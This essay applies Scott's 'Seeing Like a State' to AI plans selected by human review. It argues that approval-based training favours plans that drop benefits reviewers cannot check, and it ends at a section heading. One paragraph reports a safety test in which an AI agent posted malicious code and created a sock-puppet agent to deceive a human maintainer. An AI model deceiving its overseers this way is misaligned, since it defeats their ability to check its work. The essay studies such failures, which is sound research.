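# Does Review by Humans Push AI Plans Toward What Is Easy to Describe?

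## Legible forests and approved plans: the background

Legibility is how easily an outsider can read, compare and check something. It depends on the reader. Villagers who have always known which family farms which strip of land can read their own fields easily, but a tax collector from the capital understands little of them until someone draws a map. The political scientist James C. Scott built an account of government on this difference in *Seeing Like a State* (2020, first published in 1998). He argued that officials remake forests, farms and cities so that they can count them, and that what they cannot count tends to disappear.

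Scott's idea may apply by analogy to AI systems, which now draft plans that people review. If developers train those systems to win reviewers' approval, or keep only the drafts that reviewers approve, the plans may come to favour whatever is easy to describe and score. Considerations that are hard to put into words, or that belong to no single item of a plan, may drop out. This could happen even if the AI system has the relevant information and no hostile intent.

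Scott used the term *state simplification* for reducing a complex local reality to the few standard facts that officials need. His first chapter opens with the Marquis de Vauban's 1686 proposal to Louis XIV for a yearly census, which would let the king review the condition of his whole realm in an hour from his office. *High modernism* is Scott's term for the confidence that experts can redesign nature and society from above on scientific principles. Such experts tend to lack what he called *metis*, a Greek word for practical local knowledge that people gain by experience and find hard to write down, such as a farmer's sense of when a particular field is dry enough to plough. Scott granted that nearly all analysis needs some abstraction. He was concerned about officials who had the power to make the world match the abstraction, and his first case was a forest.

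### Scientific forestry in Germany

Eighteenth-century German princes valued forests mainly as a source of income. In Scott's slightly exaggerated summary, the crown cared about one number, the revenue from the timber that foresters could extract in a year. That number left out the many ways peasants used the forest. They fed leaves to their animals, made fences and bedding from branches, used bark for tanning and medicine, grazed livestock, and made charcoal.

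Henry Lowood traces how officials arrived at better numbers in a chapter of Frängsmyr, Heilbron and Rider's *The Quantifying Spirit in the 18th Century* (1990). The Seven Years' War (1756–63) had ruined many woods, and officials feared that fuel and timber would run short. Careful foresters divided a forest into as many plots as the trees needed years to grow, then cut one plot a year, assuming that equal areas would give equal amounts of wood. This worked reasonably well for underwood with a short growing cycle but badly for tall old timber, the most valuable crop, because plots differed more as the trees aged. The method also measured the forest in acres, while fiscal officials needed amounts of firewood and lumber.

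Around 1760 Johann Gottlieb Beckmann, a forest inspector in Saxony, began to campaign for measuring the wood itself. He sent a line of assistants through the forest a few yards apart, each carrying birch nails colour-coded by tree size. Each assistant judged the size of every tree he passed and marked it with a nail of the matching colour. In the evening Beckmann counted the nails left over. If an assistant set out with 200 nails of one colour and came back with 140, he had passed 60 trees of that size. Foresters knew from experience roughly how much wood a tree of each size gave, so Beckmann could multiply that amount by the number of trees to estimate the timber.

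Foresters who knew more mathematics soon refined the method. Carl Christoph Oettelt treated a tree as a cone, which let him calculate its volume without felling it. He also chopped up stacks of cordwood, measured the pieces, and found that a stack of about 110 cubic feet contained 14 to 18 cubic feet of air. Work of this kind led to the *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, and to tables that gave the volume of wood in, for example, a sixty-year-old pine on good soil, based on its height and circumference. The tables generally did not adjust for regional differences. Heinrich Cotta, who ran a forestry school, wanted foresters to practise until they could recall the right entry on seeing a tree. Their superior could work from the figures at his desk.

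Individual trees differ from the standard. According to Lowood, the new foresters held that these differences cancel out in the aggregate, so nobody needed to examine every tree. This is sound enough for estimating standing timber, because overestimates offset underestimates. But an effect that all the trees share, such as a slow decline in the soil, does not cancel out.

Up to this point officials had only changed how they described the forest. They then changed the forest to fit the description, which Scott regards as the decisive step. Foresters cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts at the same time in straight rows. Over several decades, Cotta's model forest went from an irregular patchwork to a regular grid. Conifers, mostly Norway spruce or Scotch pine, replaced old woods that had been about three-quarters broadleaf.

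The first generation of new forests was a great success by the foresters' own measure. The forests reversed the decline in the wood supply, gave more usable fibre and took less time to reach harvest. Crews with little skill could tend them by following a few written rules, and merchants could buy logs of uniform size. Foresters had at first seen Norway spruce as a crop that would restore exhausted mixed woods, but it was so profitable that few of them went back to mixed planting. Peasants immediately lost the grazing, food and medicines that the old woods had supplied, but foresters did not record this loss in their accounts.

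The commercial trouble took about a century to show, because a single rotation, the time from planting to harvest, could last eighty years. Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, reported that stands of pure spruce commonly fell by one or two site classes (grades of timber quality) within two or three generations, a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. Foresters had cleared away the litter and dead wood that feed the soil, and with them much of the insect, bird and mammal life that helps build it. Trees of the same age and species fell together in storms and were vulnerable to the pests that specialise in that species. The first spruces had grown well partly because the old mixed forest had built up fertility over a very long time, and growth dropped once they had used it.

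Foresters then tried to put back some of what they had removed. They hung nesting boxes in place of hollow trees, raised ant colonies for release and reintroduced spiders, in plantations that still had only one species of tree. Scott judges the results mixed.

Independent evidence supports the outline of this story, with some corrections. The decline in growth was serious enough that the Saxon finance ministry commissioned a study of it in the state's spruce forests, Wiedemann's *Zuwachsrückgang und Wuchsstockungen der Fichte in den mittleren und unteren Höhenlagen* (1925). Scott also applies the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, to the worst cases, but Der Spiegel's *Forest Dieback, Spiegel Article Series* (1981) used it for damage from acid rain, a different cause. Spruce remains fragile in Germany. After the drought and bark beetle outbreaks that began in 2018, the Thünen Institute's *Results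 of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* put the stock of spruce 220 million cubic metres, or 18.2 percent, below its 2017 level. That fits Scott's point about pests, although the figure combines pure and mixed stands, so it doesn't measure how much of the loss comes from planting one species.

Jönsson (2024), in *Historical perspectives on forestry science and monocultures*, notes that foresters were warning of disease and poor soil in German monocultures by the 1880s. His main subject is Henrik Hesselman, an early twentieth-century Swedish forestry scientist who wanted the highest possible yields and worked closely with the timber industry. Yet Hesselman dismissed uniform plantations as lifeless and unprofitable, and he recommended mixing beech with conifers because beech leaves improve the soil. Counting wood made monoculture attractive but not inevitable, since people with scientific training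 who shared the officials' goal could see what the tables left out.

### How an AI plan comes before a reviewer

Suppose a city asks an AI system, the *planner*, to redesign its bus network. The *plan* is what would be done: the routes, the timetable, the drivers' shifts and everything that follows from running them. The transport director, who is the *reviewer*, sees only a *plan description*, perhaps twenty pages of text with maps, costs and predicted journey times. She approves it, rejects it or sends it back. In other settings the reviewer may be a committee or an AI grader, a second system that scores descriptions in place of a person.

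Some of what makes a bus network good is easy to describe in such a document, including total cost and the share of households near a stop. Other things are harder to describe. For example, an experienced dispatcher may know that one connection works only because two drivers informally wait for each other, and may never have had reason to say so.

Reviewers who must judge many plans often use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a grader marks as met or not met. A plan's score is the number of criteria it meets. A rubric for the bus plan might ask whether the description states the total cost and whether the plan puts nine households in ten within 500 metres of a stop.

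The score is a *proxy*, a measure that people optimise in place of the thing they want. The city wants a network that serves its residents well for years, but it uses the score because nobody can observe that on the day of the decision.

Goodhart's law describes the usual problem with proxies, which is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is the popular version of an observation that the British economist Charles Goodhart made in the 1970s, when he wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities rely on it for control. The spruce forests can serve as an example, since heavy timber growth was a fair sign of healthy soil until foresters planted for growth alone and depleted the soil.

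### Approval as selection

Reviewers' approval shapes AI plans only when some process keeps or reinforces what they approve. Developers and users of AI systems have three common ways of doing this.

In *reinforcement learning from ratings*, reviewers compare pairs of drafts and say which they prefer. Because people are slow, developers usually fit a second model, called a reward model, that predicts these preferences by giving each draft a score r. In the standard formula, the probability that a reviewer prefers draft A to draft B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. Developers then adjust the planner over many drafts to make high-scoring kinds of draft more probable. The reward model scores each plan from its description, as the reviewers did. The planner keeps the habits it acquires in training, including on tasks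 that no one rates.

*Choosing the best of many drafts* does not train the planner, but it can still be a strong form of selection. The planner writes, say, a hundred descriptions, a reviewer or an AI grader scores them all, and the city keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a feature appears in only one in fifty drafts but reliably earns the top score. The chance that at least one of a hundred independent drafts contains it is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, so a feature that is rare in the planner's drafts becomes common in the plans the city adopts.

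The third method, *revising until accepted*, is the most familiar from office life. The director returns the draft with objections, and the planner revises it until she has no more. She can object only to what she notices, so if a revision breaks the connection that the two drivers had maintained, and the description never mentioned that connection, nothing in the next round will restore it. A developer can also combine the methods by collecting the drafts that reviewers finally accepted and training the next planner on them.

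Foresters did the forest no harm when they used their table only to estimate timber. The harm began when they used it to decide which trees to grow. Selecting AI plans for approval is similar, because a reviewer's judgement of a plan's description then influences which plans get written and carried out. Would this selection harm plans in the way that planting by the table harmed the forest?

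## The argument in five premises

The worry about approval rests on several separate claims, and a person could accept some of them and reject others. They are:

1. Some considerations that bear on a plan's worth do not fit into any description that the reviewer can check.
2. The reviewer decides on the description, before anyone knows the outcome.
3. Training or selection favours the plans that reviewers approve.
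4. Attending to a consideration that is missing from the description costs something, and the cost does show in the description.
5. The planner's knowledge of a consideration does not by itself keep that consideration in the plan.

The conclusion is that plans that go through this process will tend to lose considerations of this kind, including some that matter a good deal. The claim is about a tendency across many plans and does not imply that every approved plan is bad.

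### A merger of rural clinics

Suppose a regional health authority asks an AI planner to work out how to merge its small rural clinics into one larger health centre. The authority's board will review a description of the plan that covers buildings, staff, running costs, services and patients' travel times.

The old clinics do two useful things that are hard to include in such a document. One comes from the nurses, who live among their patients. A nurse who meets a young mother at the school gate may sense that something is wrong and visit her the next day. This consideration is tacit, because the nurse would struggle to say what she had noticed.

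The other concerns ambulances. When a village loses its clinic, some people who would have walked in with a bad cut or chest pain call an ambulance instead. The new centre is farther away, so each trip keeps the ambulance away from its base for longer. One closure makes little difference, but several cause trouble when patients from the affected villages need the same few ambulances on the same night. This is a systemic consideration because the problem comes from the closures combined.

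The planner could add a sentence saying that the merger preserves the nurses' contact with families, but the board couldn't check it, and a draft that did nothing for the families could include the same sentence. The same is true of a claim about the ambulances if its only support is a simulation that the board has to take on trust. Premise 1 is therefore about what the reviewer can check, which is narrower than what the planner can write.

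The board also votes before the merger happens, so it compares descriptions. If it could watch the new centre run for some years before deciding, late ambulances and neglected families might show up in the health records, even if nobody had described them in advance. Suppose developers then train the planner on the choices of this board and many others like it, so that the kinds of draft boards prefer become more common.

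Suppose two drafts differ only in that one keeps part of the nurses' week free for the villages. The wages for those hours appear in the budget, but the benefit appears nowhere. Call the cost *c* and the benefit *b*, measured on the same scale, and assume that the board values everything in the description correctly. Keeping the hours changes the plan's real worth by *b* − *c*, but changes its score by −*c*. Selection therefore favours the draft without the hours whenever *c* is above zero, however large *b* is. That draft is the worse plan whenever *b* is larger than *c*.

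So the argument applies where keeping a consideration has a visible drawback, *c*, and a larger invisible benefit, *b*. If *c* is larger than *b*, dropping the hours is the better choice. If *c* is zero, selection doesn't favour either option, and the hours may survive because the planner's drafts happened to include them. If *c* is very small, a board that compares two drafts will hardly favour either, although a slight preference can add up over thousands of comparisons in training. Keeping one village clinic open at night to spare the ambulances has a substantial *c*, because it adds a building and a night shift to the budget.

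Premise 5 addresses the objection that a capable planner would know better. Suppose the planner has read years of nurses' notes and ambulance logs, and gives a good answer when asked what the villages stand to lose. Drafts that act on this information still score lower than drafts that ignore it, so training makes them rarer. The knowledge protects the nurses' hours only if something else in the planner, or in the process around it, gives that knowledge weight. Something might, and people will probably disagree about this premise most.

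### Losing a consideration from the description, the plan or the planner

Three different losses are easy to confuse here. In the mildest case, a consideration is missing only from the description. The nurses keep their hours in the villages and the budget includes their wages, but the text never explains what the hours are for. Every summary leaves things out, and a short document about a health service leaves out nearly everything. The families lose nothing as long as the plan still provides for what the description omits. But a board looking for savings may well cut hours that have no stated purpose.

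The predicted harm is that the plan will leave out valuable work. The nurses spend their whole week at the new centre, and nobody visits the young mother. A longer description would not necessarily prevent this, since the board could read a hundred accurate pages about a plan that already left out the visits.

Training might also gradually remove a consideration from what the planner represents, until the planner could no longer describe what the villages stood to lose. The argument does not depend on this. It is compatible with a planner that fully represents the nurses' work but produces plans that do not provide for it. The difference matters in practice because people can ask a planner for information it still has.

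### What the argument does not assume

Nobody in the clinic case has to lie. The costs and travel times can all be correct, and the planner need not be hiding an aim of its own from the board, so a perfect lie detector would find nothing in the merger plan. By contrast, *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an AI agent tried to deceive a reviewer in a way that such a detector would have caught. The agent, which ran Anthropic's model Claude, posted malicious code to a software project. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, it created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code.

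*how to solve deception and still fail* addresses this gap. It argues that the outcomes people like can still be misleading, in ways they did not notice or care about, even if they give an AI system detailed feedback, get honest accounts of what its plans will lead to and have the final say. The five premises describe one way this could happen.

The planner need not be ignorant either, so giving it more data about village life would not solve the problem.

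### Related arguments

The closest argument to this one is about people. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that demands for openness encourage experts to give evasive accounts of what they do. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen goes further in *Transparency is Surveillance*. He argues that the public demands that experts justify their actions to non-experts, but many of the experts' real reasons are not available to non-experts. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can follow, and this pressure distorts what they do as well as what they say. He adds that a reviewer with the right training but no time is in much the same position as one without the training.

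Nguyen distinguishes three effects, which roughly correspond to the losses above. Under *deception*, a doctor acts on trained instinct and then records a reason that fits the official criteria. The paperwork is false, but the patient gets the same treatment. Under *limitation*, experts take only actions that they can find a genuine public justification for, so some good options disappear. Under *guidance*, experts come to use the public criteria as their own reasons for choosing. Nguyen cites research on American law schools, whose administrators at first weighed a magazine's rankings against other values and within a decade had mostly taken the rankings as their main goal. Presumably they still knew what else a law school is for, but they had stopped acting on it, which is the human counterpart of premise 5.

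One of Nguyen's cases also shows how a visible drawback can distort the evaluation of a policy. The US State Department rates other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions, according to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose research Nguyen draws on. Reducing poverty also reduces trafficking, but then there are fewer traffickers to convict, so a policy that works looks like a failure. Nguyen's account does not include selection. His experts change because they feel pressure, and some resist it, such as the professor who accepts fewer citations to work on an unpopular topic. Training can change an AI planner's plans even if the planner feels nothing, so his evidence about people cannot settle what a trained planner will do.

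Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI systems on human ratings, made the best-known version of this argument for AI in *What failure looks like* (2019). The first half of the essay, "You get what you measure", begins with trial and error. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Trial and error does not help much with helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether the attempt has succeeded. Christiano draws the same contrast elsewhere, for example between reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. Institutions already lean towards the goals they can measure, and he expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency because it can search through an enormous number of strategies.

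Christiano thinks people will manage for a while by noticing problems and improving their proxies, but that the system will eventually become too complex for human reasoning to repair. The repairs themselves will then come to depend on trial and error aimed at some easily measured objective. People may never all agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong, because they really will be getting richer for some time.

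This claim is much larger than the one about plans, because it ends with humanity losing influence over where society goes. Many of its examples also involve active manipulation, such as police forces that suppress complaints and hide their failures, whereas the clinic plan only leaves something out. And most of Christiano's proxies, such as profits and reported crime, are measured after people act, but the board has only a forecast. Christiano comes closer to the board's position in a comment under the essay, where he imagines AI systems that do whatever they predict will lead to videos that people rate as acceptable. He expects the videos to look fine even after things have gone badly wrong. The essay therefore supports premises 2 and 3, but it doesn't spell out why a system that knows about a hard-to-measure good would drop it, or what role visible costs play.

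Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied in the same discussion that such a halfway state would not last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media feeds that maximise clicks. That is a reasonable expectation for harms people can see, but it is less reassuring about losses like the soil decline under the spruce plantations, which took generations to show.

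Christiano still has this worry. Field reports that at a public lecture in November 2026, he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called training on human ratings a temporary fix, because it rewards a high score rather than real help. But according to *Paul Christiano*, an interview from the same month (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models. A better grader here is a reviewer that can check more, which shrinks the set of considerations that premise 1 is about.

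Other recent work on supervising AI supports individual premises. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) argues that people who oversee a system smarter than themselves cannot reliably obtain the ground truth, because the system's actions may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) holds that training on human or AI judgements only moves the target of optimisation to whoever does the judging. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) comes closer to the full conclusion. It argues that when AI agents carry out safety research, optimisation will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The argument here makes nearly the same claim about omissions in plans, but the merger plan may contain no error that anyone could point to.

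The word *legible* entered this debate through Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), which used it differently, to describe problems that AI developers have yet to solve. Dai expects company leaders and policymakers to hold back an AI system while legible problems, the ones they understand, remain unsolved. They may release the system with other problems unsolved because those problems are obscure to them or fall into a common blind spot. He concludes that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it brings the release closer and leaves less time to solve the rest. He also considers making an obscure problem legible almost as valuable as solving it.

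Dai's argument and the five premises share the idea that decision-makers can act only on what they can read. But his argument concerns a single decision to release or wait, and it includes no process that changes the thing under review. An unsolved safety problem exists whether or not leaders notice it, whereas the nurses' hours are dropped from the plan because the board cannot see their value. One commenter on Dai's post comes closer to the five premises, saying that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, with training on human ratings as the main example. The comment does not explain how this happens, but premises 3 and 4 would provide one explanation.

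Another commenter doubted that even an obvious problem makes leaders hold back. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". This is a serious difficulty for Dai, whose conclusion depends on visible problems causing delay. The argument about plans rests on a weaker assumption, that reviewers prefer some descriptions to others.

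The same commenter suggested that legibility may correlate fairly well with real importance, which is harder to dismiss. If so, the description of a clinic merger would already include most of what matters about it, and selection would remove only minor things. The five premises are compatible with this. They give the direction in which selection pushes plans, but the size of the loss depends on how much of a plan's value lies in things a reviewer cannot check.

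## How far the analogy with state planning holds

If we apply Scott's account to AI plans, the reviewer corresponds to the state, the situation the plan is for corresponds to society, and the plan description corresponds to the map. The transport director corresponds to the finance official, the bus network, with its drivers and passengers, to the forest, and her twenty pages to the timber tables.

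The political theorist Jacob Levy, in a letter published in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, a 2010 exchange on Scott's book, points out that when Scott's planners lack information about a society, they reshape it until they can know it. The transport director isn't trying to do this. But if her approvals, and those of many reviewers like her, influence which plans AI systems write, the city may still change to suit the description.

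The AI planner has no obvious counterpart in state planning as Scott describes it. The ministries mostly both drew up and judged their own plans, so planner and reviewer had the same blind spots. In the argument about AI, the two are separate, and the planner is assumed to have information the reviewer lacks.

### From ignorance to incentives

Scott's planners often knew very little about the places they planned for. In his chapter on Soviet farming, three American experts sit in a Chicago hotel room in 1928 and plan an enormous wheat farm in southern Russia. The farm produced plenty of wheat in its early years but failed as a business. According to Scott, it failed because the experts had planned a generic farm rather than one suited to the soil, weather, roads and workers at the actual site.

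The economist Brad DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, complained that Scott was repeating Friedrich Hayek without saying so. Hayek had argued against central planning since the 1930s. He held that knowledge of local circumstances is scattered among millions of people and cannot be gathered in one office, and that the people on the spot need both the freedom to act on what they know and a reason to do so.

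An AI planner weakens the first part. Hayek called it a "somewhat comic fiction" that a central planner could hold a complete inventory of a single factory's materials and tools. The idea is less far-fetched if the planner can read the factory's stock records and sensor data. It might also pick up some of what Scott called metis. A dispatcher may never have told anyone that two bus drivers wait for each other, but location records would show one bus leaving late whenever the other arrives late. Where local practice leaves no such trace, the AI planner lacks the same knowledge a ministry would, and Scott's original diagnosis applies unchanged.

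The second part of Hayek's case still applies to AI planners, because information is useful only if something leads the planner to act on it. A farmer who knows which field floods has a reason to plant elsewhere, because he would lose the crop. An AI planner that developers have selected for winning approval has no such stake in the bus network. So if the argument about AI plans is right, the problem is the planner's incentives.

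Scott's essay in the exchange gives a small example of this. France introduced a tax on doors and windows in 1798, because an assessor could estimate the size of a house by walking round it and counting openings. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible, and according to Scott the damage to rural health lasted more than a century. The peasants already knew what windows were for, but the tax on openings gave them a reason to act against that knowledge.

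Even so, the window tax was a gentler pressure than selection for approval. A household would brick up a window only if the yearly tax on it was more than the window was worth to them, so it would keep the windows it valued most. Because the household had to live in the dark room, it would weigh the lost light against the tax saved, although it might underrate the harm to its health. In the clinic merger, by contrast, selection favoured dropping the nurses' village hours however large their hidden benefit, because nothing in the selection of drafts weighed the loss to the families in the villages.

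### Villages, collective farms and chandeliers

Between 1973 and 1976 the government of Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, moved about five million people into new planned villages. Nyerere wanted to provide schools, clean water, hospitals and electricity, which could not reach families scattered across the countryside. But in Scott's account, which DeLong quotes at length, officials put many of the villages on poor soil or beside roads where the land did not suit the farmers' crops. People lived too far from their fields to guard them against pests. Crowding families and animals together encouraged cholera and livestock disease, and inspecting any single house would not have revealed this effect.

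Scott mainly blames officials who insisted that they alone had useful knowledge, while the farmers, who knew better, had no say. That makes Tanzania mostly a case of ignorant planners, and so a fairly distant precedent for a well-informed AI. But incentives probably contributed too. Nyerere had ordered the whole rural population into villages by the end of 1976. A district official could raise the count of families moved and meet that deadline by sending them wherever there was room, whether or not they could farm there.

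Soviet collectivization, the merging of peasant holdings into large state-controlled farms, offers clearer evidence about counting. Moscow pressed local officials to raise the share of households in collective farms, and by 1 March 1930 the official figure was above half. In an article published the next day, "Dizzy with Success", Stalin accused local officials of reporting farms that existed only on paper. This shifted blame away from Stalin, who had set the pace himself. He also allowed peasants to leave, and by the autumn the share had fallen to around a fifth. Meanwhile, peasants had slaughtered huge numbers of animals rather than hand them over, a loss that the percentage of households did not measure.

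The officials who made up farms knew the truth and their superiors did not, and the AI argument assumes a similar gap in knowledge. But the officials lied, and the AI argument is supposed to hold even when no one lies. The superiors' goals also differ. Scott observes that collective farms were bad at producing food but good at letting the state choose the crops, hold down rural wages and take the grain. By that standard Stalin got what he wanted, whereas the health authority in the clinic case sincerely wants healthy villages.

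Soviet industry offers a case without either complication. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories were making the heaviest chandeliers they could because planners measured their output in tons. The factories could meet their targets this way without falsifying reports, even though nobody in Moscow wanted heavy chandeliers. The people in the factories could presumably tell a good lamp from a bad one, but they made bad ones because those counted for more. The main difference from AI plan review is that the chandeliers already existed when someone judged them, so Khrushchev could see what had gone wrong. A board voting on a proposed merger has no results to examine yet.

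### A modern case of plan review

Environmental impact assessment resembles AI plan review more closely, because officials judge a written forecast before anyone builds anything. Since 1970, American law has required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of their projects in advance. For most projects that need a study, the agency writes a short environmental assessment. If the assessment finds no significant effect, the agency can skip the far longer environmental impact statement.

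Under the federal rules of the 1980s and 1990s, agencies had to consider cumulative effects, which could come from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". For example, draining one small wetland for a car park may do little harm, but a river can flood if twenty projects each drain one. McCold and Holman (1995), in *Cumulative Impacts in Environmental Assessments*, read 89 of the short assessments to see how well agencies followed this rule. Only 35 (39 percent) mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

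This supports premise 1, that some considerations do not get into a description in a form that a reviewer can check. The support is stronger because the rules explicitly required agencies to consider cumulative effects. Finding a serious cumulative effect also plausibly had a visible cost, since the agency would then have had to pay for the full statement. But the figures describe only the documents, so they don't show whether the projects themselves were worse, or whether the agencies knew about the effects they left out or had never looked for them. The review was also less independent than a health board's would be, because the agency that wrote an assessment usually made the decision too, and outsiders had to object or go to court.

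### Scott's four conditions

Scott thought the worst state schemes of the twentieth century combined four things: the administrative ordering of nature and society, a high-modernist faith in expert design, an authoritarian state able to impose its plans, and a society too weak to resist. He did not think that simplification alone produces catastrophe. Officials simplify society whenever they take a census, usually without harming anyone.

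The standard figures and rubrics that let one reviewer compare many AI plans are plainly a counterpart to administrative ordering. High-modernist faith seems less necessary here. A transport director may have only modest confidence in expertise, suspect that her rubric misses a great deal, and still choose the highest-scoring draft because she has no better way to decide. Selection can then have the same effect that faith had in Scott's cases. A new faith could make the problem worse if reviewers come to believe that an AI system plans better than any person and stop asking awkward questions.

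The power to impose a plan varies. A health authority can close clinics, but it answers to courts and elected politicians, and it can't send soldiers to move the villagers. Developers have much more power over an AI planner than a state has over its officials. A Tanzanian official who thought a site was hopeless could stall, or quietly leave a family where it was. Training changes the AI planner's habits directly, so it may leave no private judgement that could soften the rules.

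An ordinary city differs most from Scott's cases in people's ability to resist a plan. Even in Tanzania, Scott found, peasants limited the damage by running away, smuggling and complying slowly. Passengers can complain about a bad bus plan, and the two drivers can keep waiting for each other regardless of the timetable. Scott argues that formal schemes always depend on such informal practices. His evidence includes the work-to-rule strike, in which Parisian taxi drivers bring traffic to a halt just by obeying every regulation.

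This protection depends on people still doing the work. If AI systems also dispatched and drove the buses, fewer people would be able to quietly repair a poor plan, and its flaws would have to be fixed in the next version. Only the first of Scott's conditions is fully present for now, so his account gives more reason to expect small losses across many plans than a disaster on the scale of Tanzania's.

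### Were the schemes chosen because they were legible?

The analogy is weaker if Scott's planners chose their schemes out of conviction and legibility was a side effect. The economist Deepak Lal argued something close to this in a review for the Independent Institute. He drew on the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, who distinguished a state that provides a framework of law from one that pursues a common enterprise and enlists its citizens in it. Lal saw the disasters Scott described as products of the enterprise view, which legibility helped rulers act on but did not lead them to adopt.

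Tanzania fits Lal's account fairly well, since Nyerere believed in village life and did not come to that belief by comparing draft plans. The spruce forests fit it badly, because foresters kept planting them for profit.

Brasília, Brazil's planned capital, is an intermediate case in which a jury did choose between descriptions. In 1957 it picked Lúcio Costa's design from 26 entries. Costa had submitted some freehand sketches and a short text, while several rivals sent in detailed studies of population and land use. The city looked magnificent from above, but Scott wrote that arranging to meet a friend in its vast central square would be like arranging to meet in the Gobi desert. Costa's design may have won because it was easy to grasp on paper, but shared taste may explain the result just as well. The jury included Oscar Niemeyer, the modernist architect who went on to design the main buildings,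 and most of the entries were modernist too.

Scott also gives a reason for uniform cities that does not depend on ideology. Planners have limited time and money, and every concession to variety adds administrative work and expense. A planner who fully appreciates mixed, lively streets may therefore still draw identical blocks. This is close to premise 4, because the accounts show the cost of variety but not most of its benefit. It is probably the strongest link between Scott's history and the argument about AI, although in Scott's version uniformity also saves the planner effort, besides improving the figures he shows to others.

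### When legibility protects people

Scott's critics point out that people can also suffer when the state cannot see what is happening to them. DeLong's contribution to the same Cato Unbound exchange begins in 542 AD, when the Roman emperor Justinian complained that great landlords were hiring away his frontier soldiers as private enforcers. One such landlord was Flavius Apion. His tenant Anoup, whose cattle had died and who owed 15 gold coins, wrote to him begging for mercy and calling himself a slave, though he was legally free. Justinian could not see what happened on the estates, so he could not protect people like Anoup. DeLong concludes that a state that cannot see its society cannot curb roving bandits or local notables. He gives only qualified agreement, "perhaps" and "sometimes", to Scott's suggestion that local arrangements protect people from a blundering state.

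Apion had also served as the head of Justinian's bureaucracy, so the emperor depended for information on a man who gained from his ignorance. Scott makes a similar point with the film *Witness*, in which a detective searching for a boy in an Amish community fails until the boy's mother helps him. Scott warns that a guide can manipulate an outsider who has no independent way to check. A reviewer who sees a plan only through the planner's own description is in the same position. If she stopped asking for costs and checkable claims because they distort plans, she would lose her main defence against a planner that is careless or serves someone else's interests.

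Research on how states develop supports DeLong. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024) examines colonial Mexico, where a new way of refining silver required mercury. The Spanish crown controlled the mercury supply, so it could estimate how much silver a district produced. The article argues that rulers who cannot see the local economy tend to leave government to powerful local elites, and that better information lets rulers monitor those elites or replace them with their own agents. *No taxation without informational foundation* combines statistics from many countries with histories of Argentina and Chile and finds that states with accurate information raise revenue more effectively.

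States can spend revenue on palaces and wars, so evidence about public services matters more here. In *State First, Then Democracy*, D'Arcy and Nistotskaya (2017) used the quality of land registers to measure what states knew about their citizens. Countries that already had good registers when they became democracies went on to provide more public goods. They explain this partly by arguing that people are more willing to pay for shared services when the state can catch those who don't contribute. Comparisons between countries cannot rule out that competent governments produce both good registers and good services. Still, the finding makes it hard to treat legibility as a harm in itself.

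In his reply in Cato Unbound, Scott denied that he defends local practice across the board, since it often includes oppression, and he accepted DeLong's qualifier "sometimes". He wrote that legibility is a capacity, and that whether it does good or harm depends on what people use it for. His example is the French Revolution's standard citizen, who gained equal rights and also became easy to conscript for Napoleon's wars.

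This is a good answer to DeLong, but it doesn't apply well to AI plans. The health authority's purpose is faultless, yet the nurses' hours still disappear because the board compares drafts by what it can check. In the AI argument, the harm comes from selecting plans by a partial description, even when everyone means well.

DeLong's earlier review raises a different doubt, about whether the problem corrects itself. Scott thought that large companies override local knowledge much as states do. DeLong was unconvinced, arguing that businesses that try to turn workers into automatons usually fail and are replaced by rivals that value their workers' skill. Timothy Lee, a technology policy scholar who took part in the 2010 exchange, made a related point about tasteless supermarket tomatoes. He wrote that firms cannot experiment with other standards where the state sets one, but in an open market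 a firm can adopt a stricter standard and sell better tomatoes.

AI planners may face some of this pressure. A developer whose planners produced bus networks that passengers abandoned would presumably lose customers. But a shopper tastes a tomato within days, while a regional health authority reorganises its clinics perhaps once in a generation. If ambulances then arrive late, the authority may never learn whether the plan was the cause. Competition also helps less if rival developers all train their planners on the approval of similar reviewers. And one trained planner can carry the same habits into plans for hundreds of cities in different countries, whereas a ministry's mistakes were confined to its own country.

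Scott's cases don't show how common such losses would be. He set out to explain why certain schemes failed, so he had little reason to include the many censuses, vaccination campaigns and road-numbering systems that worked. The window tax and the chandeliers do show that people will knowingly make worse things when they benefit from doing so under someone else's measure. But those people had taxes to avoid or quotas to meet, and an AI planner doesn't. Experiments on trained systems are needed to find out whether training on approval has the same effect.

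## Which considerations resist description

Selection for approval can push a consideration out of a plan only if the plan description fails to convey it to the reviewer. Premise 1 holds that some important considerations are like this. The clinic merger made the premise plausible, but a description can fall short for several different reasons:

- Nobody can put the consideration into words.
- The planner can state it, but the reviewer cannot check it.
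- The reviewer could check it, but not in the time available for reading.
- It is a systemic effect, so it belongs to no single item on the description's list.

The differences matter because better writing would solve only some of these problems. AI planners already write fluently. If premise 1 were only about clumsy or incomplete prose, it would matter less with each new model.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

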